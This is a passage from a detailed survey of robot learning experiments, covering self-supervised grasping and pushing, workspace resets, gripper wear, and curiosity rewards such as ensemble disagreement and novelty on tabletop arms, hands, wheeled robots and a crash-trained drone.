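Grasping suited unattended work because the robot could check for itself whether a grasp had succeeded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, gives this as the reason early large-scale collection concentrated on grasping. Levine and colleagues' arms used two tests. If the fingers had stopped more than 1 cm apart, they were probably holding something. To detect thinner objects, the arm also took an image of the bin, opened its gripper over it and took another. If the images differed, something had fallen from the gripper.

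A poke has no obvious success or failure, so Agrawal and colleagues used the poke itself as the label. They trained a model to infer the poke's location, direction and length from images taken before and after it. A person could later give the robot an image of the arrangement they wanted, and the robot would poke the objects towards it.

### Why a crowded table matters

A random arm touches things often only if there is something almost everywhere it goes. Suppose a finger 2 cm wide makes a 10 cm push at a random place on a workspace 45 cm square, which is about the size of Zeng and colleagues'. The objects are round blocks 4 cm across. The finger hits a block if the block's centre lies within 3 cm of the finger's path. This strip, with its rounded ends, has an area of

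10 × 6 + π × 3² ≈ 88 cm²

or about 4.4 per cent of the workspace. If p is that fraction and n blocks lie scattered independently, the chance of touching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Blocks on the table | Chance that a random push touches one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 30 | 74% |

The calculation ignores the edges of the workspace and the fact that blocks cannot overlap, but the pattern does not depend on these details. With 30 blocks, an arm makes contact in most of its pushes even without a curiosity reward. With one to three objects, the number on Agrawal and colleagues' table, most unaimed pokes would miss, which is why they aimed theirs. Pathak and colleagues kept their table sparse for the same reason when they compared a curious arm with a random one.

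Successful grasps are rarer than contacts, because the fingers have to close on both sides of an object at a suitable angle. Pinto and Gupta's random grasps succeeded 8 per cent of the time, even though the program aimed at regions with objects in them. Levine and colleagues' arms succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent of their random attempts without such aiming. However, they reached into bins and had different grippers and objects, so we can't tell from these figures which way of choosing grasps was better.

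Contact also becomes rarer during a run if objects fall off the table. In the example, an arm that started with 30 blocks and lost all but three would go from hitting something in three out of four pushes to one in eight. An unattended arm can therefore run for hours and collect almost no useful data.

### Where the objects went

Pinto and Gupta report that objects sometimes bounced or rolled off the workspace when the robot dropped them. They cluttered the table instead of putting up a barrier, reasoning that with enough objects the robot would always have another one to grasp, so nobody had to stand by. They say people only switched the robot on and placed the objects.

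The paper gives no count of lost objects, but the robot could have lost one after any of its 6,266 successful grasps, because it had to release each object it lifted. It lifted something in 8 of every 100 attempts when it grasped at random and in 38 when it used the learned score, so it also released objects nearly five times as often.

Pushing moves objects off a table more steadily. Suppose each poke slides an object 5 cm in a random direction, and the object starts 25 cm from the edge of a round table. The pokes partly cancel out, so after n of them the object is typically 5√n cm from where it started. It reaches the edge after about (25/5)² = 25 pokes. At that rate, 100,000 pokes would send objects over the edge about 4,000 times. Agrawal and colleagues' robot made about 250 pokes an hour, so someone would have had to pick up an object about every six minutes.

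The 5 cm slide is a made-up example, but the group evidently had this problem. They collected a small amount of early data on an open table, then moved to a wooden arena with walls that kept objects from falling. They write that the robot could then run day and night without human intervention.

Objects in the arena still moved in ways the group had not intended. In one sequence, a bottle flipped over during a poke and went the wrong way. Agrawal and colleagues say such events were common because real objects have complicated shapes and materials.

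The walls also kept objects from falling out of the arena, so the robot could not learn what happens when it pushes something off an edge. Agrawal and colleagues use such a case to explain why a robot should predict events rather than pixels. If someone pushes a glass jar off a table, they argue, predicting that it will break matters more than predicting what each splinter will look like.

### Bins, slopes and pushes towards the middle

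If an arm keeps pushing an object around in a walled box, the object will sometimes end up in a corner, where it touches two walls and a finger can't fit behind it. Levine and colleagues used metal bins with sloped sides to prevent objects from getting wedged. An object pushed up a sloped side can slide back down when the arm lets go, much as the Poppy robot's tennis ball rolled back to the middle of its arena.

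Pinto and colleagues biased their robot's pushes towards the centre of the workspace. Once their program had found the object, it chose the hand's starting point at random from a distribution that favoured such pushes, so an object near the left edge would usually be pushed to the right. Each push partly reset the workspace without extra hardware, but the robot got few examples of objects moving outwards.

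In several later projects, a grasping arm reset its scene even more simply, just by opening its gripper above the bin and returning to its starting pose. Ibarz, Tan, Levine, Pastor and two co-workers discuss this method, among others, in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review of their experience with learning robots. They write that a robot working unattended must avoid damaging itself and must leave its surroundings in a state that lets it try again.

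Ibarz and colleagues list Pinto and Gupta among the groups that kept objects in a bin with raised sides. Pinto and Gupta's own account, which is more reliable on this point, describes a table-top that objects rolled off.

The hardest part of keeping objects in reach may be noticing when one is gone. Ibarz and colleagues ask how a program could tell from an image that something has fallen out of the bin. Zeng and colleagues used a simpler check, which was only whether the workspace was empty. Their robot worked on 30 toy blocks until none remained, and then a fresh set of 30 went in. A block that the arm had pushed over the edge therefore counted the same as one it had picked up.

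A bin doesn't help when an action uses up the object. Ibarz and colleagues list cutting food, cutting paper, writing with a marker and welding as tasks where a person or another robot has to keep bringing new material. The arms in these five projects had no tools for such tasks, and they handled toy blocks, plush toys and common household and office items. The papers' methods sections mention no broken objects.

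### Limits on where and how hard an arm could press

Levine and colleagues set the limits of each workspace by hand. Someone moved the arm to each corner of the bin and saved the coordinates. When the program generated possible movements, it discarded any that would end outside those limits or turn the gripper by more than 180 degrees.

Ibarz and colleagues describe a fuller version of the same check, which uses a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings. It rejects any movement that would leave the space above the bin or that the joints cannot carry out safely, and it limits the arm's speed. The check covers only what the engineers have modelled, such as the table and the sides of the bin. It cannot cover the loose objects because their exact positions and shapes are unknown.

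For those contacts, the engineers used a force sensor at the wrist, which stopped the arm when it hit something. The learning program treated this as a movement that ended early. Some arms also had grippers or joints that gave way under load. Levine and colleagues used such grippers, which helped with oddly shaped objects but held them loosely and tended to let them slip.

Pinto and colleagues' robot poked each object about ten times, pressing it down into the table until a sensor on the finger reached a set pressure, then pulling back. The pressure rose gradually on a plush toy and more sharply on a hardcover book, and the program learned to predict from an image of the object how sharply it would rise. The pressure limit protected the object, the finger and the table, and ended every recording at the same pressure.

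Levine and colleagues' control program also had a rule that reduced collisions. Several times a second, it estimated the chance of success if the gripper closed where it was, and the chance if it first made the best available move. If the first chance was at least 90 per cent of the second, the gripper closed. If the first was no more than half the second, the gripper rose to between 4 and 10 cm above the table before moving on. For instance, if the chance was 20 per cent where it was and 60 per cent elsewhere, the gripper would pass over the objects in between instead of pushing through them.

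None of these limits depends on how the arm's movements are chosen. A curiosity-driven arm could work in the same sloped bin with the same force sensor, although it might reach the limits more often if the results there were hard to predict.

### When moving a block earns a reward

Zeng and colleagues' robot comes closest to having a curiosity reward. It earned 1 for a successful grasp and 0.5 for any push that visibly changed the scene. The program detected changes by comparing height maps of the table before and after the push. Zeng and colleagues call the push reward intrinsic, and it resembles the reward that taught the iCub to topple a cup. But it does not depend on novelty, surprise or learning, so the robot earns the same amount for moving a block however many times it has pushed that block before.

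Like the program in Vienna, this one used Q-learning, and it valued each action at its immediate reward plus half the value of the best next action. An endless series of pushes that each move something is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. An endless series of grasps that succeed with probability q is worth q + q/2 + q/4 + … = 2q. If these were the only two choices, a robot that succeeds in fewer than half its grasps would do better to push blocks around forever. The program could avoid this by learning that some pushes make the next grasp easier. A push followed by a grasp that is certain to succeed is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, before counting any later actions.

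In simulation, Zeng and colleagues compared the program that looked ahead with a second one trained to predict only immediate results. The second program predicted whether a push would change the scene and whether a grasp would succeed, then picked the action with the highest score. With 30 objects on the table, it had a completion rate of 54.5 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent for a program that could only grasp and 100 per cent for the one that looked ahead. Zeng and colleagues think the second program did badly because, when grasps looked unpromising, it kept pushing objects until they left the workspace.

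This is the clearest measured case so far in which rewarding change for its own sake empties the table, though only in simulation. Looking ahead helped keep the blocks in reach because picking them up earned the largest reward, whereas in Vienna it gave the robots a reason to keep breaking the wall. In another simulated test, the group removed the reward for pushing. The program learned more slowly, but its final success rate was only slightly lower, so the reward for change helped early on but wasn't necessary.

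On the real arm, the full program completed 71 per cent of a set of difficult block arrangements, compared with 43 per cent for grasping alone. The group does not report how many blocks the real arm pushed off the table.

### Worn fingers

The gripper fingers on Levine and colleagues' robot arms wore unevenly. The arms started with the same hardware, but by the end their grippers differed visibly in shape. The group published images of the grippers but did not measure how much material each finger had lost.

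The researchers treated wear on the grippers as useful variety. A program that has learned from 14 slightly different grippers should work better with a new one, and theirs corrected its movements as it went, so it did not need an exact model of the fingers' shape. Their results support this up to a point. The program failed in about 20 per cent of grasps on unfamiliar objects, compared with 43 per cent for a version that planned each grasp in advance and could not correct it.

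Ibarz and colleagues later reported that the best program from this line of work was sensitive to finger wear. Its performance fell by 5 per cent after as few as 800 grasps on one robot. Between 6 and 14 arms shared about 800,000 grasps over two months, or roughly 950 to 2,200 grasps per arm per day. At that pace, an arm would make 800 grasps in less than a day.

Wear can also distort experimental results. If a group tests one program in the morning and another in the afternoon, the second runs with fingers that are more worn and may look worse for that reason alone. Ibarz and colleagues recommend comparing programs side by side under the same conditions. Wear could likewise bias any comparison between a curiosity-driven arm and a random one, unless the experimenters alternate the two.

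There is less evidence on joints. According to Ibarz and colleagues, adding independent random noise to a robot's motor commands makes it jerk, which can damage gearboxes and motors. They recommend smoothing the commands or using noise that changes gradually. The Baxters and the arm used by Zeng and colleagues largely avoided the problem because their programs picked a random target and let an ordinary motion planner choose the path. Pinto and Gupta say their Baxter was robust against breakdown and ran experiments for eight to ten hours a day. At that rate, 700 hours would have taken 70 to 88 days.

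None of these accounts includes measurements of wear in joints or cameras. Ibarz and colleagues do report camera images that were too dark to use, but this was because the ceiling lights switched off automatically for part of the night while the robots kept collecting data. They advise checking samples of the data and training on it early, since an unattended robot can collect bad data for a long time before anyone notices.

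### The people who put things back

"Unattended" runs usually still involved people. Levine and colleagues say that people only switched on the system and periodically replaced the objects in the bins to give the arms more variety. They also thank three colleagues for helping maintain the robots. In a later Google grasping project, QT-Opt, one operator looked after seven arms that ran around the clock.

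Tasks without a bin to reset them needed far more human labour. Ibarz and colleagues describe one project in which a person had to return a hockey puck after every shot, and another in which people carried a walking robot back to the start each time it reached the end of a five-metre track. Both groups stopped when the people doing this began to get back pain, after collecting only a few hours of data from fewer than 1,000 trials. A sloped bin can reset a grasping task hundreds of thousands of times, which helps explain why the largest records of robot contact come from grasping.

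*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes this kind of collection at a larger scale, with up to 96 robots that share one control program and practise manipulation tasks such as packing a phone. The program starts from human demonstrations and corrections. The robots then work on their own, and an operator marks each attempt as a success or failure and resets the scene.

When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches all the robots' successful attempts for moments that look similar, then trains more often on what those robots did next. In phone packing, the success rate rose from 79 to 98 per cent. The robots try to do the task rather than explore at random or for novelty.

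During the run with 96 robots, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or once every 35 hours per robot. Faults took up 1.3 per cent of total robot time, about 27 minutes per fault. These figures are much more precise than any from the earlier projects, but they do not show how fast the robots wear out, because they measure interruptions, which can include software failures.

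Some recent systems also automate the reset. *REVOLVE* (2026) describes a system that uses pre-programmed movements to restore the scene and steps in when the learned program fails. But a second survey titled *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that autonomous collection grows only where labelling and resets are reliable, and that its cost should include any remaining human effort. If operators still have to reset every scene for 96 robots, that effort may be considerable even if no one has to guide an arm.

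## Tabletop arms rewarded for surprise or disagreement

The random arms touched many objects because engineers had crowded the tables with them or aimed the arms' hands at them. From about 2019, several laboratories tried to get the same contact with an intrinsic reward, on a sparse table, a desk or a toy kitchen. Most either used ensemble disagreement as the reward or compared another reward with it. The arms often found the objects, but some directed much of their exploration at other things in the camera's view, including their own bodies.

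### How to calculate disagreement

The clearest figures come from the Sawyer arm of Pathak and colleagues, which had five models. Each model took the current camera image x and a proposed action a, and predicted the features of the next image. The models started with different random settings, and the program drew each one's sample of the robot's experience with replacement, so a sample could include some experiences twice and leave others out. The reward for an action was

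r = (1/k) Σ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

where k is the number of models, fᵢ is the prediction of model i, and f̄ is the average of all the predictions.

Suppose that the models predict only how many centimetres an object will slide. The numbers are invented.

| Push | Five predictions (cm) | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a bare patch of table | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At a block the robot has pushed many times | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 5 | 0.02 |
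| At a new bottle | 0, 2, 4, 5, 9 | 4 | 9.2 |

For the bottle, the squared distances from the average are 16, 4, 0, 1 and 25. They add up to 46, and dividing by five gives 9.2. The robot therefore pushes the bottle. All five models then train on the result, so their predictions move closer together and the next push at the bottle earns a smaller reward.

The formula uses the variance of the predictions, not of the errors. If the bottle slides 5 cm and two models predicted 0 and 10 cm, both are wrong by 5 cm, so their errors have no variance even though their predictions differ by 10 cm. Pathak and colleagues tried rewarding the variance of the errors in video games, and exploration was much worse.

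### Why random outcomes stop earning reward

As with the flickering light, random outcomes stop producing this reward once the models agree on a prediction. A lopsided ball in place of the bottle would show how long that can take. If the ball stopped at random after either 0 or 20 cm, the best prediction would be 10 cm.

Each model predicts the average of the outcomes in its own sample. After n pushes, these averages differ with a variance of roughly 100/n. The reward for pushing the ball is therefore about 10 after ten pushes, slightly more than for the new bottle, but only about 1 after a hundred pushes and 0.1 after a thousand. The ball's squared prediction error would stay at 100.

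That is slow for a physical robot. The group tested a version saved after the Sawyer arm had made only 700 interactions, and a hundred pushes at a lopsided ball would have been a seventh of them.

The calculation also assumes that each model learns to predict an average. A large neural network may memorise individual outcomes instead, and five networks that have memorised different outcomes could go on disagreeing. The evidence against this comes from simulations. Besides the test with handwritten digits, Pathak and colleagues used a maze containing a television that showed a random image whenever the agent changed the channel. Agents rewarded for disagreement did better there than agents rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two kinds of agent did about equally well. The group did not add a deliberate source of noise to the real arm's surroundings, so the physical experiment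 doesn't show whether rewarding disagreement keeps a robot from getting stuck on noise.

### Three objects in front of a Sawyer arm

The group placed three objects on a table in front of Sawyer, an arm with seven joints, and fixed a depth camera nearby. For each action, the program chose a point on the table, an angle for the gripper, and whether to grasp or push. The 224 × 224 points and 32 combinations of angle and movement gave about 1.6 million possible actions, most of which would miss all three objects.

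The disagreement formula doesn't contain the outcome of the action, so the program could calculate how a small change in its choice would change the reward. It then adjusted its choices toward higher reward without physically trying each alternative. The arm learned to make contact in fewer than 1,000 actions.

For the final test, the group replaced the 20 training objects with ten that the robot had never handled. They again put out three at a time and reset the table after every ten actions. The robot made contact in a reported 67 per cent of 80 actions, or about 54, compared with about 14 for random choice. The 80 actions covered only eight arrangements of the table, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

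The result shows that the robot had learned to aim at objects in general, but not whether it preferred some objects to others, or pushing to grasping. The group detected contact from changes in the camera and depth images, so a gentle nudge counted the same as a hard knock, and a touch that moved nothing may not have counted.

The group had also made contact easier to find by having every action send the gripper to the surface of the table. This prevented the program from just waving the arm in the air, even if its models were bad at predicting what that would look like.

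### Why the prediction-error version failed

The group trained a second version of the program with prediction error as its reward. In the same test, this version touched an object in only about one in 80 actions. The group writes that it seems to have collapsed.

The two versions also learned in different ways, so this result is not clear evidence of a noise trap. The robot can measure prediction error only after it moves, so the version rewarded for prediction error could not adjust its choices the way the other did. It used REINFORCE, a standard method that tries actions and then makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. REINFORCE needs many trials, and the arm had made only 700.

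In a simulation with a single object, the group gave both learning methods the same disagreement reward, and the method that calculated its adjustments learned about ten times faster than REINFORCE. This suggests that the learning method caused much of the failure on the real arm, though the group did not run that comparison on hardware.

The program may also have scored far below random choice because it narrowed its choices too early. A random arm keeps trying new places and hits something about one time in six, while an arm that keeps returning to a few bare patches of table will hit almost nothing. The paper does not describe where the failed version reached, so this explanation is a guess. The 1 per cent result is good evidence that a curiosity reward can fail badly on a real robot, but weak evidence about what a robot rewarded for prediction error will seek.

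### What the replacement rule leaves out

Someone replaced the objects after 100 interactions, or once none remained in front of the arm, so a run of 700 interactions would need at least about seven replacements.

The second condition implies the arm could push every object out of its working area in fewer than 100 interactions. It also means the robot sometimes had only one or two objects left to work with, since nobody refilled the table until it was empty or 100 interactions had passed. A person had to be available throughout.

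The paper gives no count of emptied tables, and the rule leaves out objects that the arm knocked over but left within reach.

Like the AIBO's program, this one considered only the reward for the next action, so losing an object carried no penalty. It may have favoured pushes near the edge for a while, because models trained on many examples of objects sliding and few of them disappearing could easily differ in their predictions there. Once the robot had pushed enough objects over the edge, the models would all predict the disappearance, and the extra reward would fade.

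### A small drawer on a desk

Chen, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tested disagreement in a busier setting. They placed a Franka arm over a desk with two drawers, a cabinet and several objects on top. They wanted data about the smaller drawer, in the corner, and measured how often the arm touched its handle or moved the drawer.

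The BEE method starts with a person giving the robot example images of what matters. For the desk, these were 50 images of the robot's hand at the handle with the drawer open. The program trains three classifiers to distinguish the examples from images the robot collects itself. The reward for a state is the highest of the three scores, so the robot seeks states that at least one classifier scores as similar to the examples. Because people chose the examples, this reward is not purely intrinsic. Other robots get similar guidance from language and vision models.

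Both programs simulated 1,000 sequences of ten movements, ranked them by predicted reward, and carried out one of the best five, with occasional random movements. Over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, the arm guided by examples interacted with the drawer about ten times as often as the arm guided by disagreement.

Each method had only one run on the real desk, and Chen and colleagues counted the contacts by looking through the images afterwards. Luck in a few episodes is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap over 1,000 episodes, but another run could have given a different ratio.

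The comparison measures interest in one drawer, but the disagreement program had no information that the drawer mattered. Its highest-ranked plans did not involve the drawer, and the paper gives no count of what the arm touched instead. The arm could have been exploring other objects on the desk, which would be reasonable for a curious robot even if it was useless to these researchers.

The group saw this happen in simulation. When they surrounded a door with several other objects, the disagreement program moved those objects more often than the door, though it still explored more effectively than random movement. The researchers called these objects "distractors" because they were interested in the door, but the reward treated every unpredictable object alike.

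The tenfold increase in contact brought a smaller improvement in task success. When the group used the collected data to teach the arm to close the drawer, the data guided by examples improved success by 20 per cent, with 20 attempts per method. In simulation, data from BEE led to a 42 per cent success rate at opening a drawer, compared with 36 per cent for disagreement and 31 per cent for random movement. For a door with five distractors, disagreement did slightly better than BEE, at 69 per cent against 65.

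A drawer is also convenient to explore because it cannot leave the desk. The group did not reset it between episodes, so if the arm left it open, the next episode began with it open. With loose objects, however, a person may have to reset the robot's surroundings. Chen and colleagues describe this limitation as an obstacle to collecting more data, giving the example of a robot "knocking objects off the table". They do not say how many objects fell or which program knocked them off.

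### When the robot's own arm is the hardest thing to predict

A disagreement reward can lead a robot to explore its own arm. *ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023) reports this in a toy kitchen with LEXA, an earlier program that explores where its model of the whole camera image is most uncertain. The Franka arm took up much of the image, so LEXA's data collection was aimed at correcting the model's errors about the arm. The robot never lifted a toy knife, the hardest object to use.

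A rough calculation shows how this can happen when a program adds up uncertainty over an image. The image size, 128 × 128 pixels, is real, but the other numbers are invented. Suppose the arm covers 4,000 pixels with an average disagreement of 0.01 each, for a total of 40, and the knife covers 100 pixels with an average of 0.1 each, for a total of 10. Disagreement per pixel is ten times higher for the knife, but the robot can get four times as much reward by moving its arm.

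Unlike a flickering light, the arm isn't random, so with enough practice the models would learn to predict it and the reward would shift to other things. A physical robot may not have that much time, because each new pose gives it something else to learn. The Poppy robot also went on practising hand movements long after it had learned to move the ball.

Mendonca and colleagues dealt with the problem by removing the arm from the image. They trained a program on 200 pictures to recognise the robot, masked it out, and compared what remained with the first image of the attempt. The result was a map of the places where something other than the robot had changed. Their program, ALAN, earned reward in two ways:

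- for the amount of change it expected to cause
- for disagreement among its models about what would change.

The first reward isn't curiosity in the strict sense, and neither is the one Zeng and colleagues' arm earned for moving blocks. The second reward is ensemble disagreement measured only on the objects.

The group also started the arm near an object that a detection program found, and gave LEXA the same help. The arm explored one object at a time, for 100 to 150 attempts of 20 steps each. People then showed it an image of a result, such as an open fridge, and tested ten times whether it could use its recorded attempts to produce that result.

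| Task | LEXA | Reward for change only | ALAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Pick up the knife | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Open the fridge | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Open the top shelf | 0% | 90% | 80% |

Most of the improvement over LEXA on the three doors came from rewarding visible change and ignoring the arm. Rewarding disagreement about the objects was decisive for the knife, which the arm could move by accident but not easily lift. Ten tests per task are too few to show whether the difference between 90 and 80 per cent on the shelf is meaningful.

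### Fallen knives and pots on their sides

ALAN rewarded change relative to the first image of each attempt, so a loose object that the arm had displaced could keep adding reward until the attempt ended. Putting the object back would have reduced the reward. A useful change and a mess also earned the same reward if they changed the same number of pixels.

The researchers' own measure of success was almost as tolerant. A person judged each attempt and counted it as a success if the arm pushed, lifted or knocked over the pot. That is a reasonable test of whether a robot has found a way to affect a pot, but the success counts don't measure how gently it did so.

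People stepped in for safety reasons or when an object ended up in a state the robot could not undo, "for example when the knife or pan has fallen down". The cabinet, fridge and shelf doors stayed on their hinges, so they were unlikely to need this help. The arm succeeded with the pan by taking it completely off its hook, so a success could lead to a manual reset if the gripper then lost its hold and the pan fell.

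Mendonca and colleagues call the resets minimal but don't say how many there were. They also don't describe the safety interventions, which could have ranged from a person stopping the arm just before it hit the kitchen to someone freeing a trapped gripper.

This, the replacement rule for the Sawyer arm, and the remark about the Franka desk are fairly good evidence that curious arms dropped objects or pushed them out of reach often enough for researchers to plan for it. They can't show that a curiosity reward causes more losses than random movement. An arm that touches objects four times as often has more chances to lose them, but nobody on these projects counted losses per contact. Walls and sloped bins could have kept many objects within reach, as they did for the random arms.

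### A hand that scrambles its own objects

The tendency to disturb things can also be useful. A robot that practises one task without resets may reach the goal and then stay there, so it never learns to reach the goal from anywhere else. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used a novelty reward to solve this problem on the D'Claw, a robotic hand with three fingers and nine joints.

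Two programs took turns controlling the hand. The first tried to move an object into a position that people had shown in 200 example images. The second earned reward only for novelty, and it left the object in varied positions from which the first had to start again.

The novelty reward came from a method called random network distillation. One neural network, g, has random settings that never change. A second network, ĝ, learns to copy the output of g for the images s that the robot has seen. The reward is the error of the copy:

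r = ‖ĝ(s) − g(s)‖²

The copy is accurate only for familiar images. If the beads on a rod have been at the left end for an hour, images of them there earn almost no reward, and the second program learns to move them elsewhere. Neither program predicts what the beads will do, so the reward depends on how unfamiliar the outcome is, not on how predictable it was.

Zhu and colleagues had the real hand turn a three-pronged valve, 15 cm across, and slide four beads along a 22 cm rod. The robot trained unattended, and afterwards it succeeded from nearly all the starting positions they tried, while a version without the scrambling program failed from most of them. After about 20 hours, it placed the beads correctly in more than 80 per cent of ten tests, compared with 10 per cent for random movement.

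The paper gives training times of 5 and 17 hours for the two tasks but is inconsistent about which took longer. The hand made ten movements a second, so 17 hours without a break would be about 600,000 movements. The paper gives no measurements of wear on the fingers or motors.

No one had to return the valve or the beads because neither could leave the hand's reach. In simulation, the hand also moved a loose three-pronged object, which a 30 cm square box kept within reach. The physical results therefore show that a novelty reward can replace manual resets for objects that are attached to something. On an open table, the same reward could encourage the robot to push an object off, because an empty table is also an unfamiliar image the first time the robot sees it.

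Zhu and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier projects that equipped the laboratory for resets, including one in which a second robot picked up fallen balls. They leave safe operation, among other problems, to future work.

### A reward for swinging hard

A robot rewarded for prediction error may swing its arm hard even when it touches nothing. Large swings change the camera image more than small ones, so a model that is slightly wrong about every movement makes its largest errors on large swings.

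Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, found this tendency in simulated arms and tried to correct it. Their system, DySCOVER, rewards images that its vision program reconstructs badly and movements whose results it predicts badly. To correct the second reward, a small additional program learns the usual prediction error, b, for a movement of that kind in that situation. If e is the actual error, the corrected reward is

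r = max(0, ln(e/b))

apart from a tiny constant that keeps the ratio finite. The following numbers are invented.

| Movement | Actual error | Usual error | Uncorrected reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small movement in empty air | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Large swing in empty air | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Small nudge that topples a cup | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.10 |
| Large swing that sends the cup flying | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

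Without the correction, a large swing through empty air earns over three times as much reward as toppling the cup with a nudge. With it, the swing earns nothing and the nudge earns the most. But sending the cup flying still earns nearly as much as the nudge, because the correction removes the advantage of large movements without penalising force.

The same correction should help against a noise trap. If a flickering light always produces large errors, the program learns to predict them, and the ratio falls towards one.

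Zarifis and colleagues show examples in which the corrected program moved more smoothly than the uncorrected one, but they did not measure smoothness across all their runs. The corrected program moved objects more than 5 cm about 18 per cent more often than a program that sought only unfamiliar images. The farthest it moved an object in a run averaged 17.9 cm, compared with 12.2 cm for that program. They give no matching figures for the uncorrected program, so the correction's effect on object movement is unknown. More movement was useful for improving a vision program, but on a real table 45 cm wide, the longer pushes would also bring objects closer to the edge.

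All of these results come from simulation. *Push, See, Predict* (2025), a closely related project that shares two authors with DySCOVER, used prediction error to choose informative pushes. Zarifis and colleagues say that its pushes are predefined and that its program first divides each image into objects. They don't say whether a physical robot made the pushes, so it's unclear whether the project counts as hardware work.

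### Does curiosity favour safe contact?

He, Dou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PlayPolicy* that rewards for novelty or prediction error don't steer a robot towards the safe contact with objects that skilled handling requires. They also object to safety limits that engineers set by hand, because these take too much tuning. They propose having a person demonstrate play instead.

In one experiment, a person wearing a sensor glove controlled a robotic hand with 22 joints and played with a cube, without aiming for any particular position. A program learned from minutes of this play and then handled the cube by itself for up to about five hours. The researchers expected it to pick up safe habits from the person, so they did not write a separate safety rule.

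On the real hand, the cube happened to come within about 34 degrees of a requested orientation in 38 per cent of trials with this learned play. Random joint movements never brought it that close. A second random method, which turned the cube at the same average speed as the learned play, did so in 11 per cent of trials. The result therefore depended on how the fingers touched the cube as well as how fast they turned it.

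This comparison does not test a curiosity reward, and He and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have yet to add those results. They also left ordinary reinforcement learning out of the hardware tests, partly because unstable early exploration "can damage the hardware", though they do not report any actual damage.

The criticism by He and colleagues is too general about contact with objects. The Sawyer arm learned to touch objects with disagreement as its only reward, although its designers had restricted it to actions that reached the table. But ALAN needed its arm removed from the image, and LEXA failed without that change, which supports the criticism. Their criticism about safety is better supported, since none of the novelty, prediction-error or disagreement rewards on these robots included a penalty for force.

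## Driving into obstacles, crashing and falling

The tabletop arms knocked things over but stayed fixed to their stands. A robot that drives, flies or walks puts its whole body at risk when it explores, because a bad choice can leave it against a wall or on its back. Some engineers have used curiosity to reduce such accidents, and others have chosen robots cheap enough that they could accept crashes.

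### Which objects are worth hitting

*Curiosity-driven learning of traversability affordance on a mobile robot* (Uğur, Doğar and colleagues, 2007) describes an effort to have a wheeled robot learn which objects it could drive through. The robot, Kurt3D, was about 45 cm long and carried a laser scanner. If it drives into a ball, the ball rolls away and the robot keeps going, so the group counts the path as traversable despite the collision. A box or an upright cylinder stops the robot. A cylinder on its side may roll away or stop the robot, depending on its angle. Each trial wears the robot and some may damage it, so the group wanted it to learn from as few trials as possible.

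Before each trial, the robot scans the scene and a classifier computes a score. A score far above zero means the robot will almost certainly get through, and a score far below zero means something will almost certainly stop it. Near zero, the outcome is uncertain. The robot drives forward only if the score is within a fixed distance τ of zero, a range the group calls the curiosity band. The result then updates the classifier.

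The scenes in this table resemble the group's own examples, but the scores are invented.

| Scene ahead | Score | Does the robot try it, with τ = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 2.1 | No |
| A cylinder that looks like a ball from this angle | 0.2 | Yes |
| An object at the edge of the robot's path | −0.3 | Yes |
| A large box straight ahead | −1.8 | No |

The band filters trials and is not a reward in the usual sense, but it depends on the robot's own experience and determines what the robot does. The robot skips any collision whose result is already clear. The remaining trials are borderline cases, so in many of them the robot could still hit something solid. An object that sometimes rolled and sometimes jammed might keep scoring near zero, and the robot would keep trying it, much as an agent that seeks errors keeps watching the flickering light.

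All the learning trials took place in a simulated room. The group ran 3,000 interactions for each of the robot's seven movements, and the classifier learned only from those inside the band. Uğur and colleagues compared different settings after 100, 250 and 400 interactions, whereas their earlier study had learned from all 3,000. The paper reports better learning from the same number of interactions, but does not claim that 400 interactions gave the same accuracy as 3,000. A band that was too narrow slowed learning because the robot skipped useful trials. The classifier also needed about 25 unfiltered trials before its scores were good enough to use.

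On a physical robot, this method would reduce collisions more than it would save time. The real scanner takes about 45 seconds per scan, and the robot has to scan a scene before it can decide to skip it. Scanning 3,000 scenes would take about 37.5 hours, even if the robot tried only a few of them. A real robot would also have to drive to a new position after skipping a scene, whereas the simulated one jumped straight there.

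The physical Kurt3D was used only to test the finished classifier. It correctly turned away from a waste bin and kept driving when it reached a ball.

### Crashing a drone 11,500 times

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) wanted a drone to fly indoors using a single camera. They argued that recordings of human pilots contain too few crashes to learn from, so they had a drone crash 11,500 times in 20 indoor spaces during 40 hours of flying.

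The drone took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until its accelerometer registered a hit. It then returned to its starting point, using camera images to work out where it was, and picked another direction. The drone had no curiosity reward. The group trained a first program on these crashes, then used it to fly the drone and collect harder examples, in which the drone crashed only when the program made a mistake. Pinto and Gupta had done something similar with their grasping robot. The paper does not report how many of the 11,500 crashes came from this second stage.

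The training labels came from the flights themselves. Images from the start of a flight were labelled safe for flying straight ahead, and images from just before the collision were labelled unsafe. In an empty hallway, the trained program flew an average of 115 metres before a collision, compared with 96 metres for people steering by the same camera image. The program also did better in a hallway with chairs, but people did much better in the other four test spaces. Near a glass door, for example, people averaged 84 metres and the program averaged 28. Each average comes from only five flights.

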